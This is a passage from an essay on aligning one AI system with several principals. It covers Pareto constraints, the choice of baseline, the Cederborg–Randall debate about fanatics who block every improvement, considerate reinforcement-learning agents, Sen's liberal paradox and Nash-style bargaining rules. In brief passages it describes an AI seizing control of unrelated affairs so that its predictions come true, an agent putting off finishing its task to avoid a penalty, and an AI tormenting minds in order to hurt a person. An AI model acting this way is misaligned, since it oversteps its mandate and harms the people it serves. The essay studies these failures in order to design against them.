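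Cederborg replied with the objection about fanatics, and davidad answered that the person drawn as random dictator chooses only which Pareto improvement to adopt. The baseline is a world with no superintelligence. Hurting heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so no dictator could choose it.

The world without superintelligence is the baseline that determines which plans are allowed, and the draw is the baseline that determines what each person can expect if bargaining over those plans fails. In the cake example, suppose the world without superintelligence is worth 0 to all five people. Spanking is then not allowed, whoever wins the draw. Each of the first four expects 3/5 = 0.6 from the draw, because any of them who won would take the whole cake, worth 3. If a quarter of the cake is worth 1, all four would rather share it. The fifth gets 0 either way and cannot threaten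 the others.

Cederborg accepts that this removes the fanatics' advantage, but he doubts that any plan would pass, since some people count another person's good fortune as a loss to themselves. He suggests filtering preferences instead of outcomes. The system would ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of the system counting it. The fifth person's wish would then not count. This requires a way to decide whom a preference is about, and he concedes that there would be many borderline cases.

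### Unjust, terrible and imaginary baselines

Choosing the present as the baseline protects any injustice in it. Suppose Sam has done nearly all the housework for years, an arrangement worth 9 to Nora and 2 to him. A robot that shared the chores fairly could give them 8 each, but the constraint forbids this because Nora would lose 1. Under the same constraint, a system working for a whole country could not have abolished slavery without compensating the slaveholders.

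Starting from a fairer baseline, such as an equal division, avoids this, but the principals would first have to agree on what is fair, and much of the constraint's appeal is that it avoids that argument. A reader commenting on the Arbital page imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk about it. He could divide all resources equally among living people or do nothing, and he thinks people could justifiably object to either.

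A terrible baseline, by contrast, rules out almost nothing. When the baseline was an idle robot, all four options were allowed, including the one that left Sam with 2. This matters more if the alternative to a shared superintelligence is an arms race. Suppose each person's present life is worth 100, and that without the shared system there is a 60% chance that somebody else's unsafe system kills everyone, an outcome worth 0. The baseline is then 40, so a plan that left everyone with 45 would count as an improvement, even though it took away more than half of what they have.

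davidad's baseline of "no superintelligence" seems to exclude the rival's system as well, which would keep the baseline at 100. That would block the exploitative plan, but also a plan worth 90 to everyone, even though they would all prefer it to the 40 they can really expect. So a designer has to choose between comparing plans with what would really happen, which may be dreadful, and comparing them with a safer world that isn't available.

 

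Someone also has to estimate the baseline, since nobody can observe a world without the system once it exists. A developer who wants fewer constraints has a reason to say that the chance of catastrophe is 60% rather than 10%, because that lowers the baseline from 90 to 40. The principals may also overestimate their own prospects. If Nora thought she could get 9 without Sam, and Sam thought he could get 8 without her, no option or lottery would satisfy both.

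An estimated baseline can also give the system a bad incentive. Davidad wants to lower a plan's score the further it makes the world diverge from a status quo in which no powerful AI system acts. He notes that a system can reduce this divergence by taking control of things unrelated to its task so that they turn out as predicted. If it predicted that Sam would take the bus on Tuesday, it would gain by making sure he did. Davidad's remedy is to give the system a wide range of possible predictions about human behaviour and judge its plan by the largest divergence across them. The system should then score best by leaving people alone. A commenter asked how anyone would define divergence when everything the system does has knock-on effects. Davidad gives the whole plan only about a 30% chance of working in time.

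### Why the order of changes matters

A system that runs for years will apply the constraint many times, and the results then depend on the order of proposals. Both B and C improve on the present arrangement. If the robot adopts B and treats it as the new baseline, C is no longer an improvement, because Nora would fall from 8 to 6. If it adopts C first, B is ruled out because Sam would fall from 9 to 7. Whoever makes the first proposal can therefore permanently decide between B and C.

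Lotteries don't remove this advantage. After B, the robot could still move to a lottery between A and C that gives A a probability between 1/7 and 2/7. At 1/7, the lottery is worth 8 to each of them, and at 2/7 it is worth 10 to Nora and 7 to Sam. After C, the robot can't move at all, because C is Pareto-optimal. A series of small steps can be just as lopsided. A robot that updates its baseline after each change could raise Nora from 5 to 14 a little at a time while Sam stays at 5. No step makes him worse off, but by the end he can't gain anything without a loss to her.

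Permanently keeping the original baseline avoids the lock-in, because B and C both remain better than (5, 5) and the robot may switch between them. But neither owner can rely on keeping their gains, and the original arrangement becomes less relevant as their lives change. The owners could compromise by resetting the baseline at agreed intervals, or by negotiating the whole sequence of changes in advance as a single policy.

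### People outside the circle

A policy that is better for both Nora and Sam may still be worse for their neighbour, who has to listen to the robot's saw at six in the morning. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ because of *externalities*, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and whom the beneficiary doesn't compensate.

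Two of their examples show how the failures differ. Ted wants a résumé-screening system without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the system learns to infer it from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted didn't get what he wanted. Mark's recommendation system keeps people on a social network, as he intended, but it also makes politics more polarised, and he changes nothing when he finds out. This is a failure of social alignment, and a Pareto constraint covering only Mark and his shareholders would not have prevented it.

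If the constraint counts everyone the system affects, it forbids many things that most people accept. When one company's AI system wins customers from another, for example, the rival's shareholders are worse off. Korinek and Balwit point out that society generally allows this, and they don't want to reduce externalities to zero. In their view, a system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having. They ask only that a system respect the rankings on which society generally agrees, even if a small minority dissents. These rankings can be incomplete, since society may agree that option A is better than B and C without agreeing on how to rank B against C. Larger groups agree on less, so a system that answers to the whole world has fewer agreed rankings to follow than one that answers to a club.

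This is looser than a Pareto constraint, since it allows uncompensated losses wherever most people think them acceptable. A designer who wants more protection could keep the strict constraint for the principals and add a few firm limits for everyone else. Korinek and Balwit's other proposals would help with either approach. Impact assessments, modelled on those governments require before highway construction, could identify who stands to lose. Revenue from a tax on the harm could compensate them, and enough compensation would leave them no worse off.

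Deciding whom to count is hard even for a system meant to serve humanity. Arbital's version of CEV includes every living human, among them young children and tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead and other mammals, partly because they can't withdraw their support and partly because the living can choose to care for them. The reader who imagined being dictator replies that other people could argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, or for weighting people by their present influence. He adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. That rule again measures benefit against what each person could secure alone, which favors people who are already powerful.

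### Building the comparison into an agent

Some researchers have tried to make an agent count other people's losses as it learns. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, work with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Their agent finishes its task, and then others use the same environment. It has a list of *value functions* V, each of which says how much future reward someone can expect from a given state, along with a probability P(V) for each. When it reaches a final state s′, it receives an extra reward, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" α. They compare three versions of this extra reward:

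$$\sum_V P(V)\,V(s') \qquad\quad \min_V V(s') \qquad\quad \sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big).$$

The first is a weighted sum. The second depends only on whoever would do worst. The third compares each value with its level in the starting state s₀ and counts only losses, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off and gains none for making them better off. This is the closest of the three to a Pareto constraint with the present as its baseline.

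In one of their small grid worlds, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first agent has to leave it somewhere for the rest. With the first version, the agent leaves the doll near most of the others. With the second, it minimises the distance to the doll for whoever is furthest away. With the third, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

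The third version is a penalty, though, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the starting state for Nora and Sam's robot is (5, 5) and each person's value function has a probability of one half. Options B and C each score 5. Option A scores ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5, since Nora's gain above 5 doesn't count. If the robot's reward for its own task is more than 1.5α higher under A than under the other options, it will choose A and leave Sam with 2. Only a strict rule, or a coefficient α too large for any reward to overcome, guarantees that Sam doesn't end up worse off.

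Alamdari and colleagues tested the effect of the coefficient in a world with one key, which two agents both need to make a box. In the variant they used, the agents act at the same time, and the second agent's reward, multiplied by the coefficient, is added to the first's. When the coefficient is below about 0.011, the first agent leaves with the key, and the agents score −24 and −123. Above that, the first agent takes one extra step to return the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. When the coefficient exceeds 1, the first agent lets the other go first, and the scores are reversed. In this world, a very small amount of concern prevents most of the harm, and more concern only changes which agent scores lower.

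An agent's concern for a second agent can also hurt a third. In one example, the second agent hates people walking on her garden. If the first agent gives her a coefficient of 1, it goes around the garden. If it gives her a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence at a cost of 50, and the third agent then has to take the longer path too.

The choice of baseline also arises in this work. In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues considered three baselines for a penalty on side effects: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start, and the state that would result if it did nothing at the current step. Suppose a storm damages Sam's roof. Under the first baseline, the robot loses reward unless it repairs the roof, but under the second it loses no reward for leaving the roof damaged, because the storm would have come anyway. If the robot broke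 Sam's bicycle yesterday, the third baseline gives it no reason to repair the bicycle, since doing nothing today would leave it broken.

These earlier penalties mostly measured what the agent itself could still do, as a stand-in for what matters to people. Using other people's value functions is more direct but harder. Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't worked out how to obtain realistic ones, or how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales. The agent may also learn to put off finishing its task, because the penalty comes only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if it loses some reward at every step, doesn't discount the future and has some way of finishing.

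Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues apply the same method to serving people with different values in a 2024 follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. Their example is a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, which should clean up, leave some milk for the others and keep allergens out of the food. They suggest that designers could give different groups different coefficients, or let each group combine its members' values by voting. They report no new experiments. They also say that an agent should contribute to the welfare of the whole group, which is closer to the weighted sum than to a rule against making anyone worse off.

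## Whether any policy can satisfy everyone

davidad's plan would allow only changes that leave every citizen at least as well off as in a world without superintelligence, and Thomas Cederborg doubted that any change would qualify. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* he makes the claim general. For any large group of people, he argues, whatever a powerful AI system does makes things worse for somebody, even if it does nothing. A Pareto constraint that counted everyone would then leave the system with no permitted action at all.

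### An objection without a price

Cederborg explained his reasoning in the discussion below the post. It involves Bob, who believes heretics deserve punishment, and Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic.

1. Some people, like Bob, would rather have no powerful AI system than let one that leaves heretics unpunished decide the fate of the world.
2. Nothing the system could offer these people would make up for that.
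3. Some heretics, like Dave, object so strongly to punishment that it would leave them worse off than they would be without the system, whatever else they received.
4. Among billions of people, there is at least one Bob and at least one Dave whom he condemns.

Dave is worse off with a powerful system that punishes him than with no powerful system, and Bob is worse off with one that leaves Dave alone. So no powerful system is a Pareto improvement.

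The argument is valid, and its key premise is that no amount of land or money could win Bob over. If some amount could, the system could leave Dave alone and compensate Bob. The premise can hold even if Bob's desire to punish Dave is finite. For example, if the best life the system could give Bob adds 100 to his utility, and living under a system he considers unethical subtracts 101, he will reject every offer.

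Bob objects to a future controlled by something that could punish Dave and chooses not to, rather than to Dave's comfort itself. He already tolerates Dave going unpunished today. Cederborg builds this view out of ordinary attitudes. Most people think a firefighter at a burning building has a duty to act, and many would call someone deeply unethical for witnessing a serious crime and not calling the police when it was safe to do so. Many people also care who holds power, apart from what the powerful do for them. Bob combines these attitudes with the belief that heretics deserve hell, which many people profess and at least a few presumably hold sincerely. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Althaus similarly worries that fanaticism can lock in disagreements that leave no room for trade or compromise.

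This need not be a problem for Nora and Sam, because they can find out whether either of them has such an objection before they buy a robot. But in a population of eight billion, even an attitude held by only one person in a billion is held by about eight people.

### Eleven cakes for the fanatic

Martin Randall gave the main reply on the forum LessWrong (*All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*). He noted that the world's fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, and offered a small model of why. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake, and a button can produce twenty more. A heretic's utility is the number of cakes he gets minus the amount of torture he suffers. The fanatic's utility is the number of cakes he gets, plus the amount of torture the heretics suffer, minus the number of cakes they get.

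If the fanatic gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so all ten are better off and nobody is tortured. Randall admits that this division isn't especially fair. An equal division of two cakes each would fail the test, because the fanatic's utility would change by 2 − 18 = −16.

The fanatic's share depends on how hostile he is. Suppose he loses s for every cake that a heretic receives, and he gets x of the twenty. He is no worse off when

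$$x - s(20 - x) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x \ge \frac{20s}{1+s}.$$

At s = 1 he needs ten cakes, at s = 3 he needs fifteen, and at s = 19 he needs nineteen, which leaves one for the nine heretics to share. The constraint therefore gives more cake to people who hate their neighbours more. It prevents him from making the heretics worse off than they were, a protection they lacked under the random dictator, but he can still take nearly all the gains.

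In general, an improvement exists when some feasible policy gives each hostile person enough of what he values to outweigh his displeasure at how others fare. Being able to compensate each person separately isn't enough, because two hostile people can block each other. Suppose two people receive x and y cakes, and each gains 1 for every cake he gets and loses s for every cake the other gets. Neither is worse off only if x ≥ sy and y ≥ sx, and no positive amounts satisfy both when s is greater than 1. If s = 2, giving each person a cake leaves both worse off by 1, while taking a cake from each leaves both better off by 1. A robot under a Pareto constraint could therefore throw away both their cakes but couldn't bake more for them.

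In Cederborg's more extreme version of this pair, Gregg and Jeff both want heretics to suffer, and because their religions differ, every conceivable person is a heretic to one of them. Neither would accept a better life for a heretic in exchange for anything else. Together they would block every improvement, even to a world in which everyone felt as if they were on fire.

Randall cited survey results that bear on how common such people are. Over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20% would take a punch so that someone they disliked received two. The punch result is weak evidence for Cederborg's premise, because a person who accepts one punch to inflict two is trading his own pain against someone else's at some rate, and the system may be able to offer him enough to drop his objection. The answer about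 hell sounds more like an objection that no offer could overcome, though respondents risked nothing by agreeing with it on a questionnaire.

### Whether the objection would survive reflection

The delegates in Yudkowsky's parliament would speak for people's extrapolated wishes, and Randall suspected that Bob would drop his objection after that much reflection. If there were no heretics, Bob wouldn't mind an AI that punished nobody, so his dislike of such an AI seemed to Randall to be a means to some other end. Randall also argued that Bob would accept an AI that did nothing if he got some torture of heretics in exchange, so the dislike couldn't be infinite. Cederborg replied that Bob's objection to letting an unethical AI decide the fate of the world is not a means to anything else.

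Randall then put the chance that people like Bob rule out every Pareto improvement at 20%, warning that his figures were neither stable nor precise. He gave three reasons for the low estimate. He saw a 20% chance that such people would give up their views on reflection, perhaps because morality has a correct answer or because the views are incoherent. He saw a 50% chance that some improvement would respect the views as they stand. For instance, the parliament of delegates might create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to, or many AIs of roughly human ability that each improved the world without deciding its fate. He also saw an 80% chance that delegates who knew everything and had reflected for an eternity would find a cleverer solution than either of these. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%, so his 20% makes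 sense only if they tend to fail together.

Cederborg replied that new facts or a better argument couldn't overturn Bob's view, because he didn't reach it by reasoning. Bob regards anyone who commits a particular outrage as unethical, much as a murderer remains a murderer whatever he does afterward. Cederborg also argued that even if there were a correct morality and Bob learned that he disagreed with it, he might still not want an AI that conflicted with his values to be in charge. Reflection might change one Bob, but to solve the problem it would have to change everyone like him.

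He said of the successor systems that, for Bob, building an AI that can't punish is morally the same as not punishing, and that creating a host of human-level AIs is also a way of deciding the world's fate. This answer works when a superintelligence creates the other AIs. It is much weaker when many firms each build a modest system and no superintelligence is involved. A designer who wants to stay within a Pareto constraint probably has better prospects in that second case.

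I think Cederborg's reply to the hope for a clever solution is the most important for designers, because it concerns the order of events in the plan and doesn't depend on Bob's psychology.

The constraint determines which actions the delegates may discuss, so it applies before they meet. If no action qualifies, they have nothing to discuss, and the AI's intelligence can only help it confirm that. If the delegates could use tricks to get more actions allowed, the fanatics' delegates could use the same tricks to add punishments, and the constraint would no longer protect Dave.

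Deceiving Bob would not help either. In the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg considers making the fanatics forget that heretics exist. He thinks this would change nothing, because they object to an AI that neglects its duty, regardless of what they remember.

Randall eventually agreed that the argument is correct when the baseline is a world with no superintelligence, because even a system that baked one cake and stopped would be an unethical AI by Bob's standards. He proposed comparing each action with what would happen if the system existed and did nothing. Bob could then no longer object to the system's existence, since it would exist in both cases. Cederborg responded with Bob2, who agrees with Bob about morality but doesn't consider something that never acts to be an agent. For Bob2, the idle system is harmless and any action brings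 on the dark future. Randall found Bob2 much less convincing than Bob. He thought the new baseline was better but not a solution, and agreed that if some people want others to be worse off, very likely no Pareto improvement exists.

### Setting aside preferences about other people

Economists routinely call policies Pareto improvements without checking whether anyone wants heretics to suffer. Cederborg imagines telling an economist, Erik, that his reform improves heretics' lives and is therefore worse for people who want them to suffer. Erik would presumably reply that satisfying such people isn't the job of economic policy. He has in effect already excluded their preferences, and the designer of an AI system could do so openly.

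Harsanyi argued in 1977 that even a weighted sum of people's utilities should give no weight to antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, though it should still count the other preferences of the people who have them. On his view, utilitarians count everyone's interests out of goodwill toward them, and goodwill toward one person can't require helping him to hurt another.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what others get. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, and some residents who never swim favour the pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts their preferences, the swimmers benefit from their own wishes and again from other people's regard for them. Dworkin objected that counting external preferences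 gives some people more than an equal say, whether those preferences are kind or cruel.

Either filter would let the cake button produce an equal division, since the fanatic's loss of 18 would no longer count. But "no one is worse off" would then mean only that no one is worse off by the preferences the designer has chosen to count. By all of his preferences, the fanatic is worse off by 16. Dworkin's filter also excludes preferences that few would want to exclude, such as a parent's concern for a child's future, or the opposition to animal cruelty of the small group that Yudkowsky hoped his parliament would protect. Harsanyi's filter counts these preferences, but someone has to decide which preferences are malicious.

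Randall suggested two filters closer to Harsanyi's. One would strip the delegates of any wish that another person suffer, while still letting people wish that Dave would stop cracking his knuckles. The other would apply only when the system checks whether an action leaves anyone worse off. Cederborg answered that a wish can be terrible for Dave without mentioning his suffering, as when someone thinks the universe would be tidier if all heretics received a certain treatment.

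Cederborg added a case in which nobody is hostile and the preferences aren't about people. Builders used the stones of a ruined Egyptian temple for a newer one, which later fell down too. Intef believes that whoever has the power to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. The stones can't be used for both, and each man regards an AI that makes the wrong choice as unacceptable. To make the case as hard as possible, Cederborg supposes that without the system, someone else's AI would destroy the stones and kill everyone. Intef and Ahmose would both consider that an accident, and they prefer it to a powerful AI deliberately failing to rebuild the right temple.

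Though Cederborg concedes that very few people would let the world be destroyed over this, one such pair is enough to block every action. The example is logically sound, but it makes the constraint look unreasonable, since most people would not think it unjust to overrule Intef and Ahmose to keep everyone alive. A designer who agrees accepts that some sincere objections don't count and must specify which ones.

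### A sphere that each person controls

A designer could give each person some matters to decide alone instead of sorting preferences. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even a very small amount of such individual control can conflict with unanimity. The paper starts from a common complaint against majority rule, that people should be free to choose the colour of their own walls and whether to sleep on their back or belly, even if most of the community would prefer otherwise.

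Sen requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options. He proves that no method of social choice that works for all possible individual preferences can meet this requirement, follow every unanimous preference, and avoid ranking options in a cycle.

His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings as follows, with 1 as the best:

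| Outcome | Lewd | Prude |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads the book | 1 | 2 |
| Lewd reads the book | 2 | 3 |
| Nobody reads it | 3 | 1 |

Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. The choice between Lewd reading and nobody reading concerns only Lewd, so society should prefer that Lewd reads. The choice between Prude reading and nobody reading concerns only Prude, so society should prefer that nobody reads. Both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so society should too. As a discussion on Econlib also points out, these social preferences form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, it should prefer another.

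Lewd and Prude agree only that Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it. A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) calls Prude's reading their "joint first preference", which is too strong, because Prude would most like nobody to read it. Their agreement is still enough for a unanimity rule to rank Prude's reading above Lewd's, even though Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't.

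The effect of a Pareto constraint depends on the baseline. Suppose a shared robot holds the book. If the baseline is that nobody reads it, the robot can't give it to either man, because Prude would be worse off both ways. Prude's objection to Lewd reading the book is then enough to prevent it. If the baseline is that Lewd has the book, the robot may take it from him and give it to Prude, since both men prefer that. Dworkin's filter would settle the matter by ignoring what each man wants the other to read. The robot would then let Lewd read the book and leave Prude alone, which is the liberal result, even though both men would rather Prude read it.

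One could let Prude and Lewd trade, so that Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. This respects both men's rights, since each chooses how to use his own, but the robot would have to enforce the deal by checking that Prude read the book and that Lewd never bought another copy. A reply in the tradition of John Stuart Mill applies the Pareto standard first to the choice of a code of rights, and then only to the choices people make within that code. For a system with several principals, this would mean seeking everyone's agreement on the rules at the start and not reopening them whenever a trade of freedoms looked better to both sides. Everyone would still have to agree on the code, and Bob won't agree to one that protects Dave.

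Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, approaches the protected sphere from game theory, which he thinks is missing the concept of boundaries. He uses "boundary" to mean whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. Utility functions represent what each party wants, but not where one party ends and another begins, or what each may do when they fail to agree. His outline of the *«Boundaries» Sequence* connects this omission to gaps in some approaches to AI alignment, and those gaps to existential risk.

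Critch has suggested that respect for boundaries could serve as the fallback when negotiations fail, and that people might be treated as having agreed to it without ever meeting. This would give a Pareto constraint a baseline that doesn't depend on who is strongest. Cederborg doubts that such an agreement is possible, because any fallback, such as one that leaves heretics alone, would be morally unacceptable to a large number of people. He also thinks boundaries protect too little. A clever AI that wanted to hurt a man could create minds he would care about and torment them, without touching him or letting him find out.

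### A say over what the system wants for you

That possibility leads Cederborg to consider how an AI comes to have its preferences. He argues that once a clever AI wants to hurt Steve, rules about what it may do to him won't restrain it for long, so Steve needs influence over what it comes to want concerning him. An AI has what Cederborg calls the Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI) feature if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about her it adopts. The preference filter he proposed for Yudkowsky's parliament, with its exceptions for concern and for approval, is one way to give an AI this feature.

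Cederborg argues that an AI cannot always do what humanity as a whole wants and also give each person a real say over preferences about that person. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, but everyone else wants him to be a person who doesn't. The AI could change him without side effects, nobody has any view about autonomy or rights, and all agree that the group's will is to change him. Doing what the group wants would mean changing Dave, but giving him a real say over preferences about himself would mean leaving him alone. Cederborg compares the group with a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer and discard his body, which would kill all his cells. He argues that we have no more reason to expect that doing what a group wants will be good for its members than that doing what this man wants will be good for his cells.

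Someone who values collective decisions will see this as a drawback. It is minor in the case of the knuckles, but many serious decisions are also about particular people. For example, a woman whose former partner has attacked her wants him kept away from her. He has a say over whether the system counts that preference if it is about him, but not if it is about her own safety.

Influence over preferences can't produce Sen's circle, as a right over outcomes can, because the system decides which wishes to count before it ranks anything. It drops Lewd's wish that Prude read the book, unless Prude approves, and can then rank the outcomes consistently. The exception for concern is harder to handle. Prude may sincerely want to keep Lewd from the book for Lewd's own good, and a zealot may believe that punishment will save Dave's soul. If the system uses Prude's and the zealot's own views of well-being,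 both wishes count, and Dave is no safer than before. If it uses Dave's view, the exception adds little to the requirement that he approve.

The feature also doesn't help with the temple stones, because neither Intef nor Ahmose has preferences about the other. Cederborg presents it as necessary for a safe system but far from sufficient. He recommends starting with the many individual objections that make up a Pareto constraint and giving each person a say over those that refer to her, rather than bending the rules until all the objections fit. That seems a sensible order of work, but it produces a different constraint, under which the system no longer treats Bob's objection as a reason to hold back, even though he is still worse off by his own judgment.

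### Leaving people out, or adding everyone up

A simpler way to leave the AI at least one permitted action is to give fewer people a veto. Korinek and Balwit's standard already tolerates a small dissenting minority, and a designer could also exclude anyone whom no compensation would win over. If the excluded people lose only their veto, and firm limits still protect them from harm, the downside may be small. Bob would live under an AI he despises but have the same material comforts as everyone else.

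Excluding people altogether is more dangerous. Cederborg expects that in a group small enough for Pareto improvements to exist, the members who are hardest to satisfy would dominate, and that they would demand control over the conditions under which others must live. Suppose the group consists of an altruist, who cares about the average quality of everyone's lives, and a fanatic, who considers half the world heretics. Without the system, every life has a quality of 10. A plan that raises the non-heretics to 30 and lowers the heretics to 0 brings the average to 15, so the altruist accepts it, and the fanatic welcomes it. The plan is a Pareto improvement for this group, but it would not be if the group included the heretics.

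The designer could instead give up the constraint and return to a sum of utilities, which always yields an answer. But the sum needs a common scale, and Cederborg shows that some scales give control to the same kind of person who makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. One method rescales everyone's utilities to have a variance of 1. Suppose there are n options, and Bob gives one the highest possible score and all the others the lowest. His scores vary so little that rescaling stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest to about √n. For a person whose scores are spread evenly from worst to best, the gap between the two extremes is about 3.5.

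If nine such people oppose Bob and all rank his favourite option last, he wins once there are about 970 options. Against eight billion, he needs about 8 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg thinks a powerful AI would have at least that many, because its options include every design for a successor, and there are enormously many small variations in how a successor could count votes alone. Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 would remove this particular advantage, since Bob's preference could then never count for more than one other person's.

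## Choosing among several acceptable policies

When nobody has an objection like Bob's, a Pareto constraint usually permits many policies, so the system needs another way to choose among them. Nora and Sam's robot may adopt B, worth 8 to Nora and 7 to Sam, or C, worth 6 and 9, or keep the status quo, worth 5 to each. If it can use lotteries, it may also choose A, worth 20 and 2, with any probability up to 4/7, and C otherwise. Maximising the equal-weight sum would set that probability at 4/7, which leaves Sam with no gain. Economists have developed rules that share the gains more evenly.

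### The Nash solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing, among the policies that leave neither principal worse off, the one with the largest product of gains over the baseline:

$$\left(E^1[U^1;\pi]-b^1\right)\times\left(E^2[U^2;\pi]-b^2\right).$$

Relative to the status quo, Nora gains 3 and Sam gains 2 under B, so the product of their gains is 6. Under C, Nora gains 1 and Sam gains 4, so the product is 4. A robot that can't use lotteries therefore chooses B, which maximizes no weighted sum of their utilities.

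If the robot draws A with probability p and C otherwise, Nora's gain is 1 + 14p and Sam's is 4 − 7p. The product is 4 + 49p − 98p², which is largest at p = 1/4. This policy is worth 9.5 to Nora and 7.25 to Sam, so both prefer it to B.

Nash showed that when the set of attainable utilities is convex, as it is with lotteries, his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal.
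- If the principals' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero or the unit of a principal's utility scale doesn't change the choice.
- If some policies become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

These conditions are enough to find the answer for Nora and Sam without multiplying their gains together. In every lottery between A and C, Nora's gain plus twice Sam's gain is 9. The third condition allows us to double Sam's units, so the two gains then add up to 9. If Nora and Sam could divide this total in any proportion, the first two conditions would give each of them 4.5. Nora's share can't actually go below 1, because C is the best the robot can do for Sam, but the fourth condition means this limit doesn't change the answer. Sam's 4.5 is 2.25 in his original units, which puts him at 7.25.

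The third condition is the rule's main advantage over a weighted sum. Tripling Sam's utilities made the equal-weight robot switch from A to C, but it does not change the Nash solution, so nobody has to decide how Nora's units compare with Sam's.

The rule does depend on each person's attitude to risk. Suppose the two have $90 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Nora's utility equals the number of dollars she gets, while Sam's is the square root of his, because he dislikes gambling. The product of their utilities is largest when Nora gets $60 and Sam gets $30. People with little money often have the most reason to be cautious, so the rule can give the smaller share to the person who needs the money more.

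Others object to the fourth condition. Suppose a different robot has three permitted policies, with gains for Nora and Sam of (20, 0), (0, 20) and (15, 15), and can draw lots among them. The Nash solution is (15, 15). An upgrade then adds a policy with gains of (20, 14). For any given gain to Nora, the robot can now give Sam at least as much as before. But the product of the gains is 280 for the new policy, against 225 for the old choice, so the robot adopts the new policy and Sam's gain falls from 15 to 14.

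### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth condition with one that rules this out. If new policies let the system do at least as well for one principal at every level of the other's gain, and leave the other's largest possible gain unchanged, the first principal must not end up with less. For two principals, the only rule that meets this condition and Nash's other three gives each the same fraction of the largest gain that any permitted policy could bring them. In the upgrade example, each could gain at most 20 with or without the upgrade, so the rule gives them equal gains of 15 before it and about 15.4 after.

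Nora's best permitted policy in the original example is the lottery that gives A a probability of 4/7, from which she gains 9. Sam's best is C, from which he gains 4. The rule therefore requires

$$\frac{1+14p}{9} = \frac{4-7p}{4},$$

which gives p = 32/119, or about 0.27. Each of them gets about 53% of their largest possible gain, and the policy is worth about 9.8 to Nora and 7.1 to Sam.

The weakness of this rule is that its choice depends on policies nobody expects to adopt. Suppose the household forbids any policy that gives Sam an expected utility below 6. Nora's largest possible gain falls from 9 to 7, p falls to 8/35, and the chosen policy is now worth 9.2 to her and 7.4 to him. The ban removed only policies that the robot wasn't going to choose, and the Nash solution doesn't change. A principal facing a Kalai–Smorodinsky system thus has a reason to fight for extreme options just to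 improve their bargaining position.

It can also fail when there are more than two principals. Suppose the robot can run an errand for Nora, worth 1 to her, or one for Sam, worth 1 to him, and a housemate, Tess, gains 1 from either errand. Tess's expected gain is always the sum of Nora's and Sam's, so the three can have equal gains only if they all get nothing. A coin toss between the errands would give Nora and Sam an expected gain of a half each and Tess a gain of 1.

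### Letting a random person choose

davidad's plan for a superintelligence draws one person at random and lets that person pick any permitted policy. If Nora wins the draw, she picks the lottery worth 14 to her and 5 to Sam. If Sam wins, he picks C. Averaged over the draw, A happens with probability 2/7, and the arrangement is worth 10 to Nora and 7 to Sam.

Drawing lots to decide who chooses the policy needs no formula and works for any number of people. But it can miss a good compromise, as the coin toss for a whole cake did, because the winner has no reason to choose one. It misses nothing between A and C only because the compromises there are themselves lotteries.

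Each of the three rules also rewards Sam for exaggerating the value of the status quo. If he claims it is worth 7 to him, the Nash solution cuts the probability of A from 25% to about 11% and raises his expected utility from 7.25 to 8.25.

### When the draw goes against Sam

All three rules give both people more than 5, judged before the draw. But if the robot draws A, Sam ends up with 2. A designer who also wants to protect him after the draw has to forbid A, so that the robot draws lots only between B and C. The three rules then give different results.

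| Rule | Chance of A, if allowed | Nora | Sam | Chance of B, if A is forbidden | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/4 | 9.5 | 7.25 | 3/4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 32/119 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 4/7 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Random chooser | 2/7 | 10 | 7 | 1/2 | 7 | 8 |

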